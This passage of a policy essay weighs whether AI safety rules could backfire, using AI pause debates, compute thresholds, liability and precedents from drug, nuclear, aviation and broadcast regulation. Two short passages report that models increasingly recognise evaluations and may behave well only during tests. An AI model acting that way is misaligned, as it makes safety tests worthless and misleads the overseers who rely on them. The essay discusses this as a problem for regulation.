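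Existing laws are sometimes poorly targeted. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says the definition suits AI systems in use better than the frontier models behind them. An alarming event that causes no physical damage may fall outside it. The European Commission's guidelines stretch the term to cover serious cybersecurity breaches. This is evidence that the rule was poorly targeted and that the regulator noticed and patched the problem, but not that anyone neglected a greater danger as a result.

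The obvious remedy is a narrow statute. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) defends both RAISE, as it stood in June 2025, and California's vetoed SB 1047 for being narrow. Both bills dealt with large-scale disasters and let companies choose their precautions. Under such a law, Alice's manager would have no equity clause to worry about, and Alice might have an argument for more time.

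### Standards that go out of date

Alice also complains that Congress passed the regulations before anyone had invented the technique that now worries her. A law that requires particular tests will keep requiring them after they stop being useful, and the money and time spent on them cannot go to better tests.

The forum post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* (2023) describes another way companies could exploit such a law. If a new model needs costly certification and an update does not, a developer will describe a far more capable model as a small update to the old one. The post compares this to Boeing presenting the 737 MAX as a variant of an earlier airliner. The tactic works only if the regulator relies on the developer's description. A rule requiring new tests after a measured jump in capability would be harder to evade, but someone would have to keep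 the measurements up to date.

AI testing has already changed enough to make writing specific tests into law a serious concern. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (Dickens, 2026) notes that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated, which can make the results worthless. If a legislature had written the standard tests of 2023 into law, companies might now be getting official approval for models that behave well only during tests.

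The frontier laws that states have passed since then avoid the problem by letting companies choose their methods. Salib argues that broad terms such as "appropriate" have advantages when nobody yet knows the best precautions. But a company can satisfy a broad duty with an unambitious plan, and Dickens warns that requiring companies to follow their own published plans may encourage them to publish plans that commit them to little. Such a plan wastes an opportunity, but it makes AI less safe only if it replaces a stronger plan that the company would otherwise have followed voluntarily.

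### Pauses and relocation

The most developed argument that a safety rule could backfire concerns the strictest rule under discussion, a pause on training more powerful models. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argues that a pause would likely hamper alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers make progress by testing ideas on models and correcting their mistakes. During a pause they could only test on existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 or weaker. Belrose thinks alignment research had a similar problem before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and produced theories she considers mostly useless or misleading.

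Belrose's other main argument is that a pause could end in a sudden leap in capability, leaving little time to find and correct faults. Most proposals for a pause would stop the training of new models but allow chips to keep improving. On the trend from 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, which makes it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. Developers could use all of that improvement at once when the pause ended. This stored-up potential is called a hardware overhang.

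The overhang would occur only if the pause were long, chips kept improving and the pause ended abruptly. A one-year pause on the same trend would add only about 32%. A ban on training would also reduce demand for AI chips, which would probably slow their improvement. Governments could lift a longer pause in stages. Belrose replies that a careful schedule would be politically unlikely, since countries outside the pause would be catching up and pressing the others to end it quickly.

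No government has tried such a pause, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have found that newer models can recognise tests, which people limited to GPT-4 would have had much less chance to study. This supports her point about research but weakens her case for optimism. She wrote that GPT-4 could hardly be better aligned, and that training can remove hidden hostile plans because developers can access every number in a neural network. A commenter on her essay objected that researchers could not reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that does so only in situations like its training. If the commenter is right, extra time is more valuable than she allows.

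Any heavy national rule could also make AI less safe by pushing research abroad. In another of 1a3orn's stories, a frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI companies. Researchers move to India and Australia, China keeps developing AI, and within four years the same technology exists in countries that care less about safety. Belrose predicts that the least safety-conscious researchers would join companies in countries not covered by the pause, some of them working remotely.

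A safety rule can push AI development abroad only if foreign developers are close enough to take over and obeying the rule is more burdensome than leaving. Fast Company Middle East describes an episode that bears on the first condition. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company temporarily withdrew them from everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Within weeks Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) anyone could download. Capable competitors clearly exist abroad, but the episode does not show that anyone moved or that Moonshot acted because of the restriction.

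Moving is also a poor way to escape a rule that applies to sales. The AI Act covers companies that offer models in the EU wherever they are based, so a developer that left Paris for Singapore would still have to obey it or give up its European customers. Competition can also endanger safety when there are no rules. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that when safety measures are optional, careful companies that adopt them slow down and lose the lead to reckless companies that skip them. A common rule removes the advantage of skipping them among the companies it covers. Whether the harm from relocation outweighs this gain depends on how much the rule slows companies down, and a duty to publish a safety plan slows them very little.

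### Thresholds, records and reassurance

Frontier laws often use the amount of computing power that went into training to decide which models they cover. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) describe how a developer could evade such a threshold by building several models just below it and combining their outputs. A threshold can also miss a small model that is dangerous because its makers trained it well. Belrose similarly expected developers under a pause to build models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently.

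Evasion makes the world less safe only if the substitute is as dangerous as the original and officials know less about it. The more burdensome a rule is, the more reason companies have to evade it. A company might redesign its main product to avoid a ban or a year's delay, but few would do so to avoid writing a safety plan, since even industry's own estimates put the cost of such paperwork at a fraction of 1% of a large training budget. Salib similarly argues that very few start-ups reach the RAISE bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs, and that those that do can afford to write a plan and follow it.

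1a3orn worries more about what happens when the threshold works. In the story, the law forbids anyone to train a large model without a licence, which eliminates every useful open model. Independent researchers lose the models they used for interpretability, the study of how a network produces its answers, and three licensed companies come to dominate the economy. In a companion story, an agency that rations computing power approves defence contractors, who know how to fill in the forms, and refuses a harmless interpretability experiment. Regulatory capture is here a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The argument is strong against licensing but weak against a disclosure duty, which leaves open models legal. Defenders of licensing can answer that anyone can also strip the safeguards from an open model, so the research benefit has to outweigh that risk.

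Legal liability may discourage companies from looking for dangers. Alice's manager agrees with her that the recognition fault hardly matters, then adds "don't put that in an email". A written warning can become evidence in court that a company knew of a risk and ignored it. If a company is easier to defend when it didn't know of a risk, a cautious lawyer will advise against writing such warnings and against running tests that might prompt them.

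That depends on how the law treats a company that never looked. Courts can find a company negligent for failing to carry out a reasonable test, and under strict liability the company pays for the harm whatever it knew. A duty to test and report would also remove the option of not looking, as long as the company could not design an undemanding test. Whistleblower protection, which Dickens considers almost free of drawbacks, makes it riskier to conceal a problem that staff have already found. The post's evidence is a line of invented dialogue, but the incentive it describes is real. Another weakness of liability is that an AI catastrophe could cost more than the company responsible is worth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether frontier developers would be "judgment-proof" in this sense and whether insurers could correct for it.

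Finally, a rule may do harm by making people feel safer than they are. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that documents, audits and certificates can create a false sense of control while companies shift the danger to places where regulators do not look. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements. False assurance backfires only if someone drops a precaution because of the certificate. For example, a hospital might skip its own trial of an approved system, or a legislature might decide that it had dealt with AI and turn to other issues.

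Dickens calls the legislative version "regulation fatigue". He looked for evidence on whether small measures lead to larger ones or prevent them, and found historical cases of both. He also found a 1983 review of psychological experiments on small requests followed by larger ones, which had mixed results. American states have shown no sign of fatigue so far. Illinois followed California's SB 53 with a similar law that also requires independent audits. California's law may not have led to Illinois's, since growing public concern could have produced both, but this is the opposite of what we would expect from regulation fatigue.

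### The regulatory alignment problem

Guha and colleagues, based mainly at Stanford University, offer a more systematic way to find such failures before a law passes. They call the difficulty the "regulatory alignment problem", after the worry that an AI system's goals may differ from its designers'. They distinguish between a mismatch, where the rule does not fix the harm it targets, and a value conflict, where it damages another goal society cares about.

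One of their concerns about mismatch is that rules on AI models may be a poor defence against biological weapons. People can remove a model's safeguards, so stricter control of the laboratories that could produce a pathogen might do more good. Their example of value conflict is privacy. An agency that collects as little personal data as possible may lack the information on race that it needs to check whether its decisions are fair. A mismatched rule may merely waste money, but it backfires if it displaces something that worked. A value conflict backfires when the goal it damages is safety.

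Disclosure fails to serve its purpose if companies publish material that nobody can use to judge the danger. Openness can also conflict with security, since a precise account of what a dangerous model can do may attract people who want to misuse it. Registration, in which developers give the government information about their models, depends on a sensible definition of which models count. Guha and colleagues favour a light version because it would help officials identify other models that might share a newly reported fault. A ban on using unregistered models would be much harsher, particularly for people who modify and share open models.

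They are most doubtful about licensing. An agency would need staff, criteria and reliable tests before it could approve anything, and setting these up could take years. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were choosing government work when they wrote. Licensing might also shut out poorly funded researchers whose work improves safety, in which case the value conflict would also make AI less safe. The current American administration has avoided licensing. According to the Hoover Institution, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme for sharing frontier models with federal evaluators and specified that it must not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

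Audits can fail because developers choose and pay their auditors. If the standards are also vague, an auditor has a strong incentive to approve the client's model and keep the contract. Guha and colleagues would have the government supervise AI auditors, as an American oversight board supervises the auditors of company accounts. They would begin with incident reporting, because officials who don't know what goes wrong are almost certain to write poorly targeted rules. Starting there still makes sense. SB 53 includes incident reporting, and a regulator who receives the reports can learn that another part of the law is failing.

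### How likely must backfire be?

People who accept that regulation can go wrong still disagree about what follows from that. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) prompted a long argument about this among readers of the forum LessWrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, summarised the usual case for acting, which is that regulation often misfires but a world without it is in even greater danger. Richard Ngo replied that this reasoning could excuse almost any reckless measure, and that people who expect disaster should be especially careful not to ruin the scenarios in which they are wrong. Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery on a patient who will probably die without it, and said he wanted specific measures, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do.

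A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a rule either works, reducing expected harm by *B*, or backfires, increasing it by *H*. It costs *C* in both cases. If the chance of backfire is *q*, the rule is better than nothing when (1 − *q*) × *B* is greater than *q* × *H* + *C*. The break-even chance is therefore:

*q* = (*B* − *C*) / (*B* + *H*)

In a hypothetical example, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening. A rule that works lowers that chance to 0.9%, which reduces the expected cost by $1 billion.

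| Illustrative rule | Benefit if it works | Harm if it backfires | Cost | Break-even chance of backfire |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light rule | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | 45% |
| Light rule, larger backfire | $1 billion | $3 billion | $0.1 billion | 22.5% |
| Heavy rule | $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.8 billion | 10% |
| Heavy rule, larger backfire | $1 billion | $3 billion | $0.8 billion | 5% |

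A rule that costs little can be worth passing even if it is almost as likely to do harm as good, but an expensive rule needs much better odds. An expensive rule should also bring a larger benefit when it works, but its supporters have to show that the extra benefit justifies the extra cost.

Many rules will neither help nor backfire, which makes the test harder to pass. If the light rule has only a 30% chance of producing its $1 billion benefit, its expected benefit falls to $300 million. Subtracting the $100 million cost leaves $200 million, so the chance of a backfire that does $1 billion of harm must stay below 20%. If success were worth only $100 million, the rule could not cover its cost unless it was certain to work.

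Kokotajlo and another commenter, Matthew Barnett, made a similar calculation for a pause. Barnett noted that about 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI would have saved them all, a one-year pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to benefit people now alive. Kokotajlo thought that a pause just as AI reached human-level general ability would improve the odds by at least ten points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so he doubted that any measure could reduce it by ten points, though he found it plausible that a pause could reduce it by more than 0.7. Belrose expects a realistic pause to increase the risk, in which case it would not benefit people now alive even if the delay caused no deaths.

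## What happened when other industries were regulated for safety?

AI safety laws are too new to have much of a record, so people on both sides argue from older industries. Critics of regulation usually cite medicines and nuclear power, where economists have measured large losses, while supporters cite aviation. Economists still dispute how much of each result the rules caused.

### Medicines after thalidomide

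Around 1960, doctors in many countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities as a result. The drug never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), judged the company's tests inadequate. But American doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, women who took them early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies.

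Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. A 1938 law had required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe, but let them sell it unless the FDA objected within a fixed period. The amendments removed that deadline, required evidence that the drug worked, and gave the FDA control over tests on people. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, so the episode is a much better argument for the new controls on testing than for the requirement to prove effectiveness.

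Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what the 1962 drug amendments cost patients. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To separate the law's effect from other causes, he assumed that companies introduce more new drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors rise, and fewer when many drugs are already available. He fitted this model to data from 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict that, without the amendments, companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. He attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

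Peltzman concluded that most drugs launched before 1962 worked, which suggested that the lost drugs would not have been mostly useless. He reasoned that doctors fooled by advertising would learn from experience, so sales of a bad drug would fall, but demand for the pre-1962 drugs hardly fell in the four years after their launch. He estimated that the amendments cut the value that patients gained from each year's new drugs, beyond what they paid for them, from $491 million to $82 million. He put the savings on useless drugs at $139 million at most, and at $56 million if doctors learned from experience. He estimated that the net loss, including the effect of weaker price competition, was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

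One of Peltzman's own tests fits this conclusion less well than he suggests. Reviewers for the American Medical Association had doubts about 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960–62 and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. The share of doubtful drugs fell by about half, though with so few drugs this could be chance. Peltzman also leaves safety out of the paper, a large omission because the law was passed in response to babies born with deformities. He studied safety in separate work and, according to Seidman, had so far found no significant benefit.

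The more serious objection is that the law may not have caused the decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list several other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required, and better laboratory science would have made testing more expensive anyway. Peltzman's model includes none of these, so any effect they had appears in its results as an effect of the law.

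Grabowski and his colleagues used Britain as a comparison. British companies had access to the same science and had lived through thalidomide, but until 1971 Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 prices.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---:|---:|
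| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s American productivity had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level and British productivity to about a third. If the British decline shows what would have happened in America without the amendments, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug. The full statistical analysis estimated that the law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which explains a little over a third of the total rise. These estimates may be too low, since Britain introduced some safety reviews in 1963 and British companies also had to satisfy the FDA to sell in America. After Britain tightened its own law, British productivity fell faster than American productivity. Peltzman was probably right that the amendments reduced innovation a great deal, but wrong to blame them for all of the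 decline.

### The drug lag and the cost of both errors

A delay also harms patients when a drug exists but they cannot get it. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs available in Britain and America from 1962 to 1971 and found that America had considerably fewer new ones, a gap that became known as the drug lag. He examined the medical evidence on most of the missing drugs and generally concluded that American patients should have had them. According to the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain.

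When Senator Gaylord Nelson held hearings on the criticism in 1973, an FDA official replied that he knew of no important foreign drug "known to be safe and effective" that Americans lacked. Seidman points out that this was nearly true by definition, because the FDA decided what counted as known. British doctors could prescribe practolol, a heart drug that some patients with asthma tolerated better than the American alternative. But practolol also shows why the FDA was wary, because British doctors later found that it could seriously damage the eyes and abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

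Part of the lag came from how the FDA applied the law. Staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs, could block any heart medicine. The agency approved no new heart medicines from 1968 to 1972. Managers then removed some of the bottlenecks, and by 1974, with the amendments still in force, Wardell himself testified that the FDA had improved markedly.

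In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for deadlines on its decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at no more than about 56,000 years.

A single drug, Vioxx, could reverse that result. The painkiller was on sale from 1999 until 2004, when its maker withdrew it because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in America. If 44% of these patients died, each losing 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies more than 600,000 lost years. Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate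 because it came from a model with many assumptions. The agency might have approved Vioxx even without a deadline.

Researchers at Harvard found that drugs approved just before a deadline, including Vioxx, were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA replied that its own figures showed only a small difference, which could be due to chance. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it (CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*).

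A drug regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that does nothing or reject one that works. For a trial of a given size, making the first error rarer makes the second more common. By convention, regulators accept a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead looked for the threshold that would minimise the total expected harm from both errors for each disease, using public data on how much death and disability the disease causes.

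In the working-paper version, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was 27.9%, because patients with a disease that kills quickly and has no good treatment lose little by trying a drug that may fail. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2%, so the usual standard is too lenient. A single standard for all drugs will therefore be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others.

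### Why regulators lean towards refusal

Regulators usually know that the public will punish them for approving a dangerous product but not for delaying a good one. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified, and journalists can trace their injuries to the decision. If it delays a good drug, people die of the disease they already had, and their families seldom learn that a treatment was waiting for approval. If no company ever developed the drug, nobody can identify the people it would have saved.

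Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said Congress had held so many hearings to criticise drug approvals that his staff had not tried to count them, but they could not find one in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug. A congressional aide told Seidman that hearings were pointless without press coverage, which is much easier to get for a patient injured by a drug than for a drug that was never approved.

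Unequal blame can change decisions a great deal. Suppose a drug would save 100 lives if it is safe and kill 100 people if it is not. An official who weighed the lives equally would approve it if the chance of harm was below 50%. An official who expected only a tenth as much blame for deaths from delay as for deaths from the drug would approve it only if that chance was below about 9%. This bias does not require laziness or corruption, and more expertise would not remove it.

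Other pressures push towards approval, and an agency's bias depends on which groups are organised enough to complain. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, told a Senate hearing that industry's influence on the FDA was a thousand times greater than that of consumer groups, and companies know when the agency delays their products. Patients can also draw attention to delays. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency created quicker routes to approval in the following years.

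### Nuclear power and the price of safety

Reactors in the United States became more expensive as companies built more of them, whereas most technologies become cheaper. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a standard design did not help, and in three of the four designs they checked, the first plant was the cheapest.

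Critics of regulation often blame safety rules for the rising cost of nuclear plants. Eash-Gates and his colleagues tested this by breaking the cost of a common plant design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. A government database from 1988 lists possible reasons, including rapid growth in safety rules, redesigns to meet new requirements, and work that crews had to do twice. It does not show how much each contributed.

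For a more exact answer, they studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction, another 30% to research and design changes, some of which also aimed at safety, and the remaining 40% or so to a fall in productivity that no regulation had directly required. In surveys, building workers blamed much of their lost time on missing materials and tools.

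The 30% figure covers a building that accounts for only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, and it leaves out any effect safety rules had through design or morale. It therefore can't be used as the share of nuclear costs due to regulation, or as an upper limit on that share. Still, the figure makes it hard to argue that regulation alone explains those costs.

International comparisons suggest that nuclear construction costs depend on how governments regulate as well as how strictly. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Nordhaus, writing for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, argued in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that only the United States had seen dramatic increases. He linked them to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which delays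 grew for the plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that construction times for those plants reached 13 to 17 years, while French costs rose more modestly. Changing the requirements for a half-built reactor is especially expensive because crews may have to tear out finished work.

But Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, dates the change from falling to rising costs to the late 1960s and the 1970s, so Three Mile Island cannot have started it. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, also accuse Lovering and her co-authors of selecting favourable data and leaving out interest. Any estimate of the cost of delay must include interest, because at 7% a year, a dollar borrowed ten years before a plant opens grows to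 a debt of almost two dollars by the time it does.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider radiation standards based on the assumption that every dose carries some risk, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. No company has had time to build a plant under the new system, so its effect on costs is unknown. The most recent large American project suggests that faster licensing will not be enough to control costs. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia received their licence in 2012, but the second did not enter service until 2024, and their cost rose from $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

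### Deaths from closing reactors

Closing reactors or making them more expensive can cause deaths if more dangerous power sources replace them. Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power stations to predict how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The researchers estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and that these deaths far outweighed the benefits of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste.

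After the Fukushima accident, Japan closed its nuclear reactors and imported fossil fuels to replace them, which raised electricity prices. People then used less heating. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared regions with different price increases and estimated that higher prices led to at least 1,280 additional deaths in cold weather in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014, more than they attributed to the accident itself.

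Both studies estimate deaths statistically. No doctor could trace any of those deaths to a reactor's closure, which is one reason they had little influence on politics. Both also examine shutdowns, so they are more relevant to an AI pause than to a duty to test. Fukushima doesn't support lax rules, because stricter regulation before 2011 might have prevented both the accident and the closures that followed. A commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

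### Child seats, seat belts and airliners

American airlines let children under two travel on an adult's lap. Requiring a safety seat would protect them in a crash, but most parents would then have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is much more dangerous than flying. Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman estimated in 2003 that compulsory seats would prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year in the air. If more than 5% to 10% of the families switched to cars, the additional deaths on the road would exceed the lives saved.

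Even if no families switched from flying to driving, a cost of $200 per trip would mean spending about $1.3 billion for each death prevented. The Federal Aviation Administration decided against a mandate in 2005, citing the danger of families driving instead. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, doubted that many would. The rule never took effect, so nobody has observed how many families would switch.

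People may also respond to a safety rule by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Peltzman argued in 1975 that this had happened with cars. Engineers' estimates implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety equipment that the law required from the 1960s. He compared actual deaths with a forecast based on earlier trends and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. He argued that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully, and that some of the danger moved to pedestrians. His figures over time fitted this explanation, but his comparison between states did not show the same shift to pedestrians.

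In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested whether seat belts make drivers more reckless, using data from every American state. Because people may wear belts more often where roads are dangerous, they looked at changes in belt use that followed new laws requiring it. If belts make drivers reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom belts don't protect, should rise. Cohen and Einav found no significant rise. Belts did reduce deaths overall, though by less than the government had claimed. This kind of risk compensation remains possible in other settings, but here it did not come close to cancelling the benefit.

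Commercial aviation grew rapidly under strict safety rules. Governments certify aircraft designs, license pilots and mechanics, and investigate crashes. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reboredo Gil calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death fell from one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Passenger numbers grew more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019.

This does not prove that the rules caused the improvement. Jet engines became more reliable, and airlines had their own reasons to avoid frightening customers. But strict safety regulation did not stop the industry from growing. Congress helped when it began removing federal control over American fares and routes in 1978 but kept the safety rules. New airlines could compete on price, but not by lowering maintenance standards. Regulators also learn from near misses, because American pilots have been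 able to report mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme since 1976.

Aviation has had failures of oversight too. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### What carries over to AI

The harm caused by delay carries over most directly to AI. If a model would help researchers find treatments, holding it back for a year harms patients who will never know they were affected, just as the drug lag did. Blame would also be as uneven as it was for drugs. An official who approved a model that later helped someone build a weapon would face public hearings, while one who held back a harmless model would mostly hear from its developer. An AI licensing agency would therefore probably become too cautious over time unless Congress also held it accountable for delays. A disclosure requirement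 largely avoids this problem because nobody has to approve the model.

However, the experience with medicines is a poor guide to how much risk to accept from AI. A patient with pancreatic cancer who tries an unproven drug takes the risk and stands to gain from it, unlike most victims of an engineered pandemic. Peltzman's calculation also assumes that doctors discover bad drugs through experience and stop prescribing them. That works for a useless cough medicine, but society could not learn that way from a catastrophe that killed millions. Vioxx shows that one rare failure can outweigh years of smaller gains, and the worst AI failures could be much larger.

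Lawsuits can't easily replace regulation for medicines or AI. VoxEU's *Regulating safety and efficacy prescription drugs* defends direct control of medicines partly because a company can escape large damages by declaring bankruptcy. Liability for AI catastrophes has the same weakness.

Frontier AI also has very few developers, and each model serves many purposes. Delaying a general-purpose model would hold back its use in medicine, programming and teaching at once, whereas an FDA delay to a heart drug affects only the patients who would take it. The same length of delay could therefore do more harm. But a regulator with a handful of companies to watch can get to know each of them well, which the FDA could not do with thousands of doctors testing drugs. Such close contact also makes regulatory capture easier, as happened in Japan's nuclear industry.

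AI changes much faster than any of these products. A drug's active ingredient stays the same for decades, so the results of a slow trial remain useful. Developers replace their leading AI models within months, so a two-year approval process might finish after the model was obsolete. But regulators can also cause delays and expensive rework if they keep changing requirements during construction, as in the American reactor programme. AI rules would have to let tests change between models while keeping them fairly stable for a model already in development.

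The biggest difference is that AI has no record of catastrophes, so the benefit in the break-even calculation remains a guess. Barnett and Reboredo Gil could count deaths per boarding, and Cohen and Einav could compare states before and after a law. Aviation's confidential reporting suggests a partial remedy, which is to collect reports of near misses, since they are far more common than crashes.

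## What happened when regulators outside AI gained leverage over speech?

The agencies that regulate drugs, reactors and aircraft seldom have much to gain by influencing opinion. Broadcasting and banking are closer precedents for the worry that AI safety rules could become rules on political content. In both industries, American officials held powers meant for technical or financial purposes, and some used them against lawful speech or unpopular customers.

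### The first radio licences

In the 1920s, American radio stations interfered with each other by broadcasting on the same frequencies. The Radio Act of 1927 required every station to obtain a licence, and a new Federal Radio Commission had to decide whether each licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The act also prohibited censorship. Congress was trying to stop the interference, but the public-interest test was broad enough to apply to anything a station did.

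John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor, was among the first to lose a broadcasting licence under this test. For three half-hours a day on his station, KFKB, he diagnosed listeners from their letters and prescribed medicines identified only by number. On one day in April 1930 he prescribed for 44 people and told 34 of them to buy his own preparations. The fees that druggists paid on these sales provided almost three-quarters of the station's income over three months.

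The commission refused to renew the licence of Brinkley's station, and a federal appeals court agreed. *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (Robb, 1931) held that because frequencies were limited, the commission had to consider the "character and quality" of a station's service. It rejected the charge of censorship because the commission had not inspected Brinkley's programmes before he broadcast them. Few people would defend Brinkley's medicine, but the same reasoning applies to programmes on other subjects. Any station that expects officials to review its past programmes has a reason to censor itself.

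The same court soon applied the precedent to opinion. Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister, controlled a station in Los Angeles. An examiner heard ninety witnesses and recommended renewing its licence, but the commission refused. It objected, among other things, that Shuler had attacked the Roman Catholic Church, that his talks were sensational rather than instructive, and that he had twice been convicted of using them to try to obstruct justice. Groner (1932), in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n*, cited the Brinkley decision and held that the government could refuse to renew the licence of someone who had used it to broadcast "defamatory and untrue matter".

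The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) replaced the radio commission in 1934. A year later, one of its commissioners recommended closing another Kansas station that still carried Brinkley's talks. The trade magazine *Broadcasting* (1935) wrote that the case might become the first legal test of whether the agency could threaten stations that would not drop particular programmes.

### The Fairness Doctrine

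From 1949 the FCC also imposed the Fairness Doctrine, which the U.S. Supreme Court later described as requiring broadcasters to cover public issues adequately and reflect opposing views accurately. A related rule gave people airtime to reply to personal attacks.

The best-known case began when the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook on air at a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. Cook demanded free airtime to respond (Middle Tennessee State University's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*). The FCC supported him, and in 1969 so did the Supreme Court. Broadcasters had argued that stations would avoid controversy if each attack required them to give away airtime. The Court called this danger "at best speculative" and said the FCC could act against stations that avoided controversy. It also found no proof that the shortage of frequencies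 was over.

Later evidence made the danger look less speculative. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, investigated the background to the case for his 1976 book *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* and found that Democrats had organised fairness complaints against conservative broadcasters. The campaign began under President Kennedy in 1963, when supporters of a nuclear test ban treaty demanded airtime to answer its opponents, and continued through the 1964 election. Bill Ruder, who had worked in Kennedy's Commerce Department, told Friendly that the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. A small station might earn only a few dollars from a preacher's 15-minute programme, so dropping him was cheaper than giving away another 15 minutes and paying a lawyer.

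In 1969 Jeb Magruder, an aide to President Nixon, proposed having the FCC monitor the television networks for bias. In September 1972, as the *Washington Post* investigated Watergate, a White House tape recorded Nixon predicting that the paper's owner would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. Within months, rival applicants, some with ties to Nixon, challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both, though its share price fell sharply. The tape is good evidence of what Nixon wanted, but it does not prove that he arranged the challenges.

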